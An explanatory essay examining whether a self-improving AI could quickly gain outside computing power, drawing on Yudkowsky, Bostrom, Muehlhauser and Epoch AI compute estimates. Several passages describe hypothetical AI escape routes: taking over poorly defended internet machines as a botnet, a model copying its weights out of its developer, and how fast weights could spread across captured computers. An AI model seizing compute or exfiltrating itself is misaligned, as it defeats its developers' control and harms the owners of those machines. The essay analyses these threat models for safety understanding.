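# Could a self-improving AI quickly acquire large amounts of outside computing power?

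## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence improves itself, or designs a better successor, and each improvement makes further ones easier to find. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted him in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could, and its successors would soon far exceed human ability.

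Theorists call an AI's passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it the takeoff, and they disagree widely about how long it would last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted a fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, with a slow one, lasting many years or decades. The takeoff could be slow if the AI needs many more computers to keep improving, because designing, manufacturing and installing them takes years. Some theorists reply that the AI could use computers that already exist, by renting them, buying them, breaking into them or receiving them from willing people.

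### Compute, weights, training and inference

Compute means computing power. Engineers measure it in operations per second, or by how many chips of a standard type would do the same work. Most large AI models today run on GPUs, chips that were first made for computer graphics and that do many simple calculations at once. The H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, is a common standard, and an "H100-equivalent" is the amount of compute that one H100 provides.

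A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model. To run elsewhere, an AI needs a copy of its weights and machines with enough memory to hold them. To make a smarter model, it generally needs to train one, which takes far more compute at one time than running a single copy.

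Holden Karnofsky used estimates in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* which imply that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. An AI at a large company might therefore have an enormous workforce before it acquired any more machines. Outside compute, meaning machines that the developers did not initially assign to the AI, matters most to an AI whose developers own little hardware, or own plenty but will not let the AI use it.

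Hardware might set the pace of self-improvement for several reasons. Much AI research consists of training variants of a model and comparing them, and each experiment uses chips. More chips also allow more copies of an AI to work at once, larger models, or the same model at higher speed. An early forecast, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), estimated when superhuman AI would arrive based partly on when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Sotala's *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010) listed hardware among four kinds of advantage that an AI might have over people. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner named limited compute for experiments as a plausible bottleneck on an intelligence explosion, although he doubted that it or any other bottleneck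 would definitively slow one down.

### Four routes and three conditions

Renting is the most ordinary route. Cloud companies lease computers by the hour, so a customer with money can use more machines without waiting for a delivery. Buying takes longer, since the buyer has to find chips, a building and an electricity supply, but the buyer then controls the hardware. Breaking in means running on other people's machines without their consent, as criminals already do with botnets, which are large sets of compromised computers controlled together. Finally, people might give the AI compute. Developers might assign more machines to a promising system, investors might pay for them, and volunteers might donate spare capacity, as many have done for scientific projects.

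An AI could combine these methods. It might earn money and use it to rent computing power, or persuade its developers to buy more. The compute multiplier summarizes the result of any combination. It is the AI's compute after the acquisition divided by its compute before. A program that starts on ten machines and gains ninety has a multiplier of ten.

Outside computing power could produce a sudden takeoff only if all three of the following conditions hold. First, there must be enough compute in the world that the AI could obtain. Second, the AI must get access quickly, because a purchase that takes three years to arrive cannot explain a takeoff that lasts three weeks. Third, the added compute must actually speed up self-improvement, and even a thousandfold increase overnight would not help a program that works as well on one computer as on a thousand.

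### Yudkowsky's resource bonanza

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the research institute now called MIRI. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff.) The relevant post, "Hard Takeoff", has a section on what Yudkowsky called resource bonanzas, which are sudden large gains in the hardware available to an AI.

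Yudkowsky had already explained why self-improvement might behave unlike ordinary progress. If a constant effort raises some ability *y* at a steady rate *m*, then *y* = *mt*, a straight line over time *t*. But if the ability itself supplies the effort, as when an investor puts the interest on a bond into more bonds, the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. Then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential curve *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky expected a real AI either to run out of improvements and stall or to accelerate sharply. He thought a moderate, human-paced rise was improbable because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One of his readers objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right, and Yudkowsky's expectation rests on his judgement about how returns behave,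 which the equation illustrates.

Yudkowsky presented a bonanza of computing power as a way for a stalled AI to start progressing again. He imagined a fairly sophisticated general AI running on a cluster of a thousand CPUs, the ordinary processors in servers and desktops. The AI is still improving itself, but it would need another fifty years to make just the changes it already has in mind, so for practical purposes it has stalled.

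The AI then studies the software that runs on the internet's computers and takes over all the poorly defended ones. Yudkowsky thought this might take only patient, fairly low-grade reasoning about a very large amount of machine code, which he considered people badly handicapped at working with. He also suggested a lawful alternative, in which the AI might discover some service with practically unlimited demand and rent huge amounts of computing power to supply it. Half of that power would be enough to pay the bills, and the AI could use the other half for itself.

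Yudkowsky stipulated that the AI's algorithms stay the same while it gains a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more hardware. How much the extra hardware helps depends on those algorithms. He conceded that with a poor algorithm, a vast increase in computing power brings only a modest, linear improvement, and he said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to encode common-sense knowledge by hand, on a computer the size of the Moon. A program that searches blindly through possibilities, as chess programs do, needs exponentially more time for each further step in performance. A system that uses the regularities in a problem gains much more from the same increase. Yudkowsky placed his imagined AI somewhere in between, and supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve itself 10 times as fast.

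On those figures, the fifty years of planned changes would take five. That is a large gain but not an explosion, so the argument needs a further step. Every later improvement to the AI's code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would have a bigger effect than before and be more likely to lead to other improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. Atoms split the same way in a larger pile, but each neutron has more material to pass through and is more likely to cause another fission. At some size the pile passes, in his phrase, from "subcritical to supercritical".

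Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements. One improvement then sets off a chain of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the chain keeps growing until something else stops it. A modest change in the average can therefore have an unlimited effect if the AI was already near the threshold of 1. Yudkowsky gave no reason to think that it would be. He claimed only that a bonanza could conceivably push a slowly improving AI over the threshold, and he excluded an AI that is "just stupid".

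He used biology as evidence that extra hardware makes a mind more capable. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large. Natural selection got from such a primate to a human with increases of that order, so ability cannot have grown only logarithmically with processing power along the way (logarithmic growth would mean that each further step in ability requires multiplying the hardware again). He cautioned that software changes in the brain probably mattered much more than size. He also cautioned that adding brains is different from enlarging one, since four chimpanzees together do not equal a human. This second point weakens the case for scattered machines, which most naturally give an AI more copies of itself, unless it can make them work as a single larger mind.

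As part of the same comparison, Yudkowsky wrote that hominid brains grew fivefold in about five million years, and he asked readers to compare that with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

These numbers are suppositions. Nobody had measured how the speed of self-improvement responds to compute, since no system that improved itself in the required sense existed in 2008. Pairing 10,000 with 10 assumes that speed rises with the fourth root of compute; a square root would have given a factor of 100. The essay also doesn't support the five minutes with an estimate of how long it would take to find the machines, gain control of them, copy the AI across and get it running. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

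The amount of computing power an AI starts with matters as much as the multiplier. An AI that started with a thousand CPUs and gained 10,000 times as many would have ten million, a third of the 30 million computers that one participant in a later online argument attributed to the very largest botnets. An AI that already occupied 100,000 data-centre GPUs would need a billion for the same multiplier, which is more than exist.

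In the debate, Hanson disputed how much a self-improving AI would gain more than whether it could get the hardware. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart led a skilled team that planned to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. As Hanson and Yudkowsky recount, the team produced hypertext and networked computers years ahead of others, but it never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. If self-improvement is like that, a lone AI with ten million computers may still lack much of what it needs. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team wasn't a fair test because its tools improved its own abilities far too little. He added that the first AI to take over the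 internet's poorly defended computing power might then defend it against other AIs.

### "Moments later" and the machines that rendered *Avatar*

Luke Muehlhauser later made a stronger claim. Danaylov (2012), in *Luke Muehlhauser*, introduced him as executive director of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. Muehlhauser wrote that somebody might develop a superhuman machine in a server cluster somewhere, but once it had an internet connection "it will be everywhere moments later".

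The sentence set off a long online argument. Defenders read "moments" loosely, as minutes or hours. They said that the claim required little beyond what criminals already did, since individuals without unusual gifts had built large botnets. They added that an AI could do all its planning before anybody connected it, which would leave bandwidth as the only real limit. A sceptic replied that the US National Security Agency could not take over the internet within moments if the President ordered it to, despite its large staff and all the data it had already collected. The sceptic questioned why a newly connected machine, which still had to gather that data, would do better. Maciej Cegłowski made fun of the same premise in the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, where the imagined AI needs only a connection to "hack its way into anything it likes".

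The dispute became more useful when the parties separated controlling a machine from using it. One of the main defenders conceded that an AI could hardly copy its entire code and memories across the internet in a few seconds, unless it already had a very fast connection, and thought a few minutes more reasonable. Another participant took "moments" to refer only to gaining control. The AI would need a fair amount of time, and probably better hardware, to spread itself over the captured machines and be able to survive the loss of many of them. With today's large models, even minutes look optimistic, because a terabyte of weights takes more than two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

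The sceptic then asked whether the first such AI would need a supercomputer, and used the film *Avatar* (2009) for comparison. Weta Digital, the New Zealand studio that produced the film's effects, had rendered it on some 4,000 servers with 35,000 processor cores, 104 terabytes of RAM and three petabytes of storage. The sceptic suggested that it would be hard to assemble that much computing power illegally. A commenter replied with a calculation based on the cheapest desktop computers then on sale.

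| Resource | *Avatar* machines | One cheap desktop | Desktops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 35,000 | 2 | 17,500 |
| Working memory | 104 terabytes | 4 gigabytes | 26,000 |
| Disk storage | 3 petabytes | 500 gigabytes | 6,000 |

Memory is the scarcest of the three, so it determines the number of desktops needed, which is 26,000. The commenter doubled this to 52,000, because a botnet that used all of each computer's capacity would lose members even faster than usual. Twenty-two known botnets had been at least that large. The commenter thought renting that many desktops would cost about $2,500 a month at the prices criminals then charged.

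Two 2010 sources roughly support the inputs. Data Center Knowledge's *Avatar, Hollywood and the Data Center* gives the same 35,000 cores and 4,000 servers, while Blades Made Simple's *The Hit Movie Avatar Processed on HP Blade Servers* gives the same 104 terabytes of memory but over 40,000 processors. Matching the higher processor count would take 20,000 desktops instead of 17,500, but matching the memory would take more than that, so memory would still determine the total.

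The sum omits nearly everything that made those machines a single facility. Weta's storage fed the processors over two dedicated connections of ten gigabits per second, according to Data Center Knowledge, and a later description, pixelsham's *Weta Digital* (2017), puts the network capacity to the studio's rendering machines at 200 gigabits per second. Home computers of the period shared slow household lines. The studio's servers ran around the clock, often at full capacity, whereas people switch their desktops off. The home computers' 104 terabytes of memory would also be divided into 26,000 separate pieces of four gigabytes each, so a model too large for one piece would have to be split, and its parts would then have to exchange data constantly.

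These problems have little effect on rendering, because one computer can work on a frame of film without knowing what the others are doing. The commenter made this point, noting that rendering is very parallel and that slow connections might therefore matter less than they seemed to. The film doesn't show whether an AI's thinking can be divided as neatly. Even a purpose-built cluster loses a good deal of its speed to coordination. TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists one of Weta's clusters from 2008 with 5,120 cores and a theoretical peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second. It reached 27.3 trillion on the standard test, about half its peak, even though its processors shared one local network.

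The target was small by present standards. The same entry implies about ten billion operations per second for each core. If all 35,000 cores matched that, the *Avatar* machines had a combined peak of about 350 trillion operations per second, which one to ten H100s can match, depending on the numerical precision compared. The commenter showed that criminals of the time controlled as many processors as a film studio, but a studio's computing power was a poor guess at what a powerful AI would need. The calculation also did not address the "moments" in Muehlhauser's sentence.

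### Processing power as the limit

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-modification alone could achieve what enthusiasts expected. In an interview from about 2012, Demski considered a human-level AI that runs at human speed and has a very fast internet connection. Demski put its chance of raising itself to massively superhuman intelligence at "very near zero", whether within hours, days or five years. Demski reasoned that intelligence combines processing power and knowledge. The AI could keep gaining knowledge through its connection, but processing power would become the limiting factor, and rewriting its own code would not fix that. Such a system might become superhuman within five years, but not massively so.

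This contradicts the idea that an AI could become more capable just by thinking on the machine where it started. It doesn't refute the bonanza argument, and in one respect supports it, because it makes everything else depend on getting outside compute. Demski made the same point. If the system did copy itself or otherwise gain processing power, the estimates rose to 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years.

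Demski was also fairly confident that an AI could find some extra capacity. In the interview, Demski roughly estimated the chance of human extinction from badly designed AI by multiplying the probabilities of five conditions: the AI has long-term goals of its own (0.1), nobody has socialised it (0.1), it works out how to use spare computing power on the internet (0.9), its goals are very bad for people (0.5), and it has no peers of similar ability (0.1). The result was 0.00045. Yet Demski thought it much less plausible that one AI could take over the internet alone, and held that an AI would need processing power on that scale before it could safely ignore its rivals and the human race. These are one researcher's guesses, and Demski said that the final figure came out well below earlier attempts. They are useful mainly for the gap between 5% within days and 90% within five years, which shows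 that someone who regards hardware as decisive can still expect the acquisition, or the progress that follows it, to take years.

### Bostrom's hardware overhang

Bostrom gave the argument its most careful form in the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Recalcitrance can be low even if better algorithms are very hard to find, because it may be easy to give the AI more to read or more hardware to run on.

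Bostrom reasoned that once the software reaches human level, more computers can run more copies of it, and faster computers can run each copy faster. He thought it less straightforward whether more hardware would also improve the quality of the AI's thinking. For copies and speed, the only difficulty would be getting the machines, and he described how that difficulty changes over time. In the short term, twice the money buys twice the computers, and a project can avoid waiting for delivery by using cloud services, though it might prefer its own machines if it cares about secrecy. He added in a parenthesis that botnets might also serve in certain scenarios. Somewhat later, prices rise as digital minds use a growing share of the world's computers and investors bid for the rest. Over a longer period, manufacturers respond with new factories and better chips.

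He calls the favourable case hardware overhang, meaning that when somebody creates human-level software, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explained how such a surplus could build up. If computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remain very difficult, hardware accumulates for decades without the one program that could make full use of it. When that program arrives, it can spread across the existing machines, and AIs soon outnumber humans.

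The story depends on the hardware arriving early, the software arriving late, and the AI being small. Bostrom noted that a system that starts on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, whereas a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. He expected that buying hardware might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power, but said this depended on how little the project had used beforehand. At the end of the chapter he allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project on expensive supercomputers, "which cannot be cheaply scaled". This was one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow takeoff, although he thought a fast or medium one more likely.

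Some readers of the book took that concession further than Bostrom did. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes and discussion of an online reading group, one participant asked why a project would reach human level on very little hardware. If hardware is cheap, helpful and can partly replace good software, the developers should already have bought plenty of it, and the overhang would be gone before the takeoff began. Another participant suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that a weaker system could not, but thought this would help a handful of people working in a basement and make little difference to a project with a government behind it.

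The objection has become stronger since then, because the leading developers did go on to train their models on enormous numbers of chips. At constant prices, expanding a $1,000 computer a thousandfold costs $1 million, while doing the same with a $10 billion cluster would cost $10 trillion.

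## How much computing power exists for an AI to obtain?

Expanding a $10 billion cluster a thousandfold would take more AI chips than chipmakers have ever made. The most detailed public count comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips must first be built into servers, installed in data centres and connected to power. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, or about 12 million if it takes six.

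Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount of compute sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed the release of ChatGPT. Its growth has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

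At these rates, the stock would reach roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. It tripled during 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year, and the estimate assumes they added 2.5 times as much in 2026. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, based on July figures, just over 60 very large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, while the growth rates give only about 33 million for the middle of the year. Part of the difference may be because Liang's 12 million includes sites still under construction.

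Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in one quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI, a leading AI developer, was using for all its work at the end of 2025.

### How the estimates are made

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the AI hardware revenue that the company reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. These estimates can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said that the company had sold 4 million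 chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI estimates 2.5 million, while Huang's figure was 3 million.

Other makers' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue and the chips' price from the cost of their parts. For Amazon, it relies on one company disclosure, the size of known data centres and a few analysts, and it describes these figures as the least certain. Most of the 90% intervals in the data span a factor of about two, so a true value could easily be 1.5 times the central estimate or two-thirds of it.

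Epoch AI adds different chips together by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵, and a recent Google chip counts as 2.3 H100s. Real performance differs from this peak, especially for inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. An AI trying to run more copies of itself would therefore have gained more from that year's new chips than the H100 count suggests.

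The totals leave out some smaller chipmakers and don't subtract worn-out chips. Neither omission should matter much, because the makers that Epoch AI covers supply the large majority of AI compute and most of the stock is less than two years old.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. An AI that obtained nothing from these five could therefore reach at most 29% of the total. AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

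The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google and Meta own their chips, but their AI laboratories share them with other parts of the business, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates what each developer uses from disclosures of electrical capacity, reported spending and studies of individual data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five developers thought to have the most compute. The central estimates total 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 38% of the 16 million then running, assuming installation took three months.

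Others therefore held more than half of the world's AI compute. Some of it ran models from smaller companies or models that anyone can download, and some was used for work other than language, such as biology, video and recommendation systems.

### What is for rent, committed or idle

Nobody outside the industry seems to know how much of the stock a new customer could rent. The big cloud companies divide their chips among paying customers, their own AI laboratories and AI features in their other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes even the ranking of these three uses by size as quite unclear. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes the chips that run its Gemini models for business customers. Meta has no cloud business.

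According to the published shares, Meta's chips made up about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the half of Google's chips outside its cloud business made up about 12%. OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 18%, nearly all of it rented, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was using another 4%, mostly in its own data centres. These shares add up to about 44%, which leaves at most 56% for everyone else. The remainder, which included nearly all the compute in China and whatever Microsoft and Amazon kept for themselves, was also mostly in use.

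Large customers also reserve capacity well in advance, so a data centre may have a tenant before it is finished. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity, to be delivered over several years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station, and OpenAI's entire computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The published figures don't show what fraction of the world's compute is under such contracts.

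Prices suggest that little working hardware stands idle. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, which would be odd if cloud companies had many unrented machines. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still said demand for AI chips exceeded supply. However, customers can leave rented machines unused overnight, which neither prices nor sales figures would reveal.

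Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million are in operation. The other 4 to 8 million are in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. They are the clearest idle stock, but an AI could not use them until people had installed them. To get a large amount of working compute, an AI would mostly have to outbid or displace somebody who was already using it.

### Computers outside the data centres

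Epoch AI's count excludes gaming graphics cards, although some AI researchers use them, as well as ordinary PCs, phones and the chips in self-driving cars. These devices far outnumber data-centre chips, but each does much less computing. Gaming, cars and everything else outside data centres have brought in less than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. Revenue is only a loose guide to computing power, since gaming cards are cheap for the arithmetic they can do.

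To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, 100 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would in theory add 10 million H100-equivalents. A billion PCs and phones, each a thousandth as fast as an H100, would add one million. Even if both guesses are several times too low, data centres hold a large part of the total, and their share is rising quickly. Their chips are also more useful to an AI. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a substantial piece of a large model, and is connected to others by a fast network, while a home gaming card might have eight gigabytes and no such connection.

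Specialised AI chips were rare in 2016, so it made sense to measure the world's computing power by counting general-purpose computers. Writing for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2016) estimated in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* that all the world's computing hardware could perform between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, 100,000 to 760,000 H100s would match that, fewer than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. This comparison overstates the newer chips' advantage, because computers in 2016 generally worked with longer numbers, and an H100 runs at a quarter of its 8-bit speed or less when working with 32-bit numbers.

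### The compute multiplier

The gain from outside compute depends on how much the AI already had. Call the world's AI compute *W* and the AI's starting share *s*, so that it begins with *sW* and everyone else has (1 − *s*)*W*. If it then obtains a fraction *f* of everyone else's, it gains *f*(1 − *s*)*W*. Dividing the new total by the starting amount removes *W* and leaves the compute multiplier:

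multiplier = 1 + *f*(1 − *s*)/*s*

An AI that starts with a millionth of the world's compute and obtains 1% of the rest multiplies its compute by about 10,000. If it starts with 10%, obtaining 1% of the rest multiplies its compute by only 1.09. If the AI took everything, *f* would be 1 and the formula would reduce to 1/*s*, so an AI with a tenth of the world's compute can multiply its compute by at most ten using machines that already exist.

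The table applies the formula to the five developers, with two small projects for comparison. It uses the figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

| Starting point | H100-equivalents | Share of world | Multiplier from 1% of the rest | Multiplier from all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small project | 16 | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small company | 1,600 | 0.01% | 101 | 10,000 |
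| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 3.8% | 1.25 | 26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6.2% | 1.15 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7.4% | 1.12 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 9.9% | 1.09 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 10.9% | 1.08 | 9 |

The developers' shares are uncertain, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million chips. OpenAI could therefore multiply its computing power by at most about 5 if it has 2.19 million of 12 million chips in operation, or about 13 if it has 1.25 million of 16 million. The 10,000-fold gain in Yudkowsky's example is possible only for an AI that starts with no more than a ten-thousandth of the world's compute, which was about 1,600 H100s at the end of 2025. An AI that started with that many would have to acquire all the compute in the world.

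One per cent was 160,000 H100-equivalents. That many H100s would cost $4 billion at $25,000 each. The largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, Colossus 1, had fewer, at 100,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. By the end of 2026, one per cent would be about half a million H100-equivalents.

The biggest developers have probably increased their shares since. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and newer chips provide more compute for each dollar. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies with a combined 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If they split that equally, acquiring all the rest of the world's compute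 would multiply either company's supply by 10 at the start, by about 5 after two and a half years, and by about 2.5 after five.

### Basements and giants

The arithmetic supports the objection from the reading group on Bostrom's book that extra resources would help a basement project far more than a giant one. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 through ordinary contracts. At that pace it grows by 8% in about three weeks, the same gain as taking 1% of everyone else's machines. Taking every AI chip in the world, the theoretical maximum, would multiply OpenAI's compute by nine, equal to about 19 months of its usual growth. A giant project's AI would gain something by having the machines at once, but a ninefold increase is small next to the thousandfold gains assumed in the bonanza argument.

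A large AI company could also find extra compute internally. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers. If a self-improving AI began with the research half, the company could double the AI's compute by giving it the other half. To double its compute by theft instead, the AI would have to capture about 6% of all the AI compute outside OpenAI.

If the basement project's AI grew from 16 H100s to 160,000, it would have 10,000 times its original compute but still only about a tenth of OpenAI's. To match OpenAI, it would need 11% of the world's stock. Acquiring outside compute could therefore let a small project catch up with the leaders, but the project would overtake them only if it also had much better software, which would then account for most of its lead. It would also be odd for such an AI to appear first on 16 chips, when several companies have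 roughly 100,000 times as many to experiment with.

One reply is that a giant company, rather than someone in a basement, could train the AI. Somebody could then steal a copy, or the model could copy itself out. The copy would keep the abilities from its training, but it would start on whatever machines it reached first. In an online discussion of an imagined escape like this, a commenter supposed that the developer had 15% of the world's AI compute, enough to run about a million copies of its model at once. Each copy would then need about 0.15 millionths of the world's stock, or two or three H100-equivalents on the end-2025 figures. If one escaped copy later obtained 1% of the world's AI compute, its multiplier would be about 67,000.

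The reply restores the large multiplier and explains how a very capable system could end up running on very little hardware. That alone would not make the escaped copy the fastest-improving AI in the world, because the original would still be running at the developer. With 1% of the world's compute, the copy would have 160,000 H100-equivalents, while a developer the size of OpenAI would have over 800,000 for research alone and the same model to help with that research. To improve faster, the copy would need an advantage the developer lacked, such as a willingness to attempt changes the developer considered too dangerous.

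The comparison changes if the developer does not let its model work on improving itself. The model then has none of the developer's compute for that purpose, however many chips the company owns, so its gain should be measured from zero rather than from the developer's share of the world's compute. Obtaining 160,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere would be a large gain if the model could use them for research.

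## Can scattered machines work together as one AI?

An AI that obtained 160,000 H100-equivalents in a single data centre could use them much as a large developer would. The same compute spread over thousands of offices and homes would be less useful, and for some purposes almost useless. Even a fast chip can only work on data that is in its memory or arrives in time over a network. Networks differ in bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, and in latency, the delay before a message arrives. An operator can buy more bandwidth, but the latency between two cities can't fall below the time light takes to travel between them.

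The AI might use the machines to run many independent copies of itself, to run one model too large for any single machine, or to train a new model. Independent copies barely need a network once they are running. A model split across machines needs low latency, and training needs a lot of memory and bandwidth.

### Fitting and copying the model

In a common format, each of a model's parameters, or weights, takes up two bytes. Compression to four bits cuts that to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 10 trillion parameters would still take up 5 terabytes after this compression. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would need eight servers. That would leave only 120 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, so a practical installation might need ten or twelve. The weights alone would fill 625 gaming cards with eight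 gigabytes of memory each.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model from Marin, an open research project, that has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. This design reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the other parameters.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for a common training method, because the chips must hold the weights at two levels of precision, the latest proposed changes to them, and running statistics about earlier changes. For the Marin model, this comes to about 8.6 terabytes, which would fill at least 44 of Nvidia's B200 chips before counting any intermediate results. A four-bit copy for running the finished model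 would take about 270 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one server with eight H100 chips.

The AI must also copy its weights to the new machines. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares this with two other connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, and the AI company Imbue provided 400 gigabits per second for each GPU in a cluster of 4,088 H100s.

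| Connection | 16 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 megabits per second | 36 minutes | 37 hours | 7.7 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 minutes | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| Training cluster, 400 gigabits per second | 0.3 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |

An AI could use the machines that already have the model to send out more copies. If each machine with the full terabyte passes it to one more at one gigabit per second, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours, and about a thousand machines have it after 22 hours. Ordinary file-sharing software is faster because a machine can pass on the pieces it has while it waits for the rest. Copying a large model therefore takes hours or days, which is compatible with a takeoff that lasts weeks.

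### Many independent copies

Once a copy is running, it needs to exchange little except text. A token is only a few bytes, so even a slow home connection can carry the output of many copies. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a copy that spends an hour on a task. Rendering *Avatar* similarly required little communication between machines.

Machines that can hold the model are hard to find. The 5-terabyte model needs a group of servers with fast connections between them, and such groups are rare outside data centres. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would fit on one 24-gigabyte gaming card. Shrinking the model greatly increases the number of usable machines, but the smaller model is generally less able. Extra copies may not make up the difference, as with Yudkowsky's four chimpanzees.

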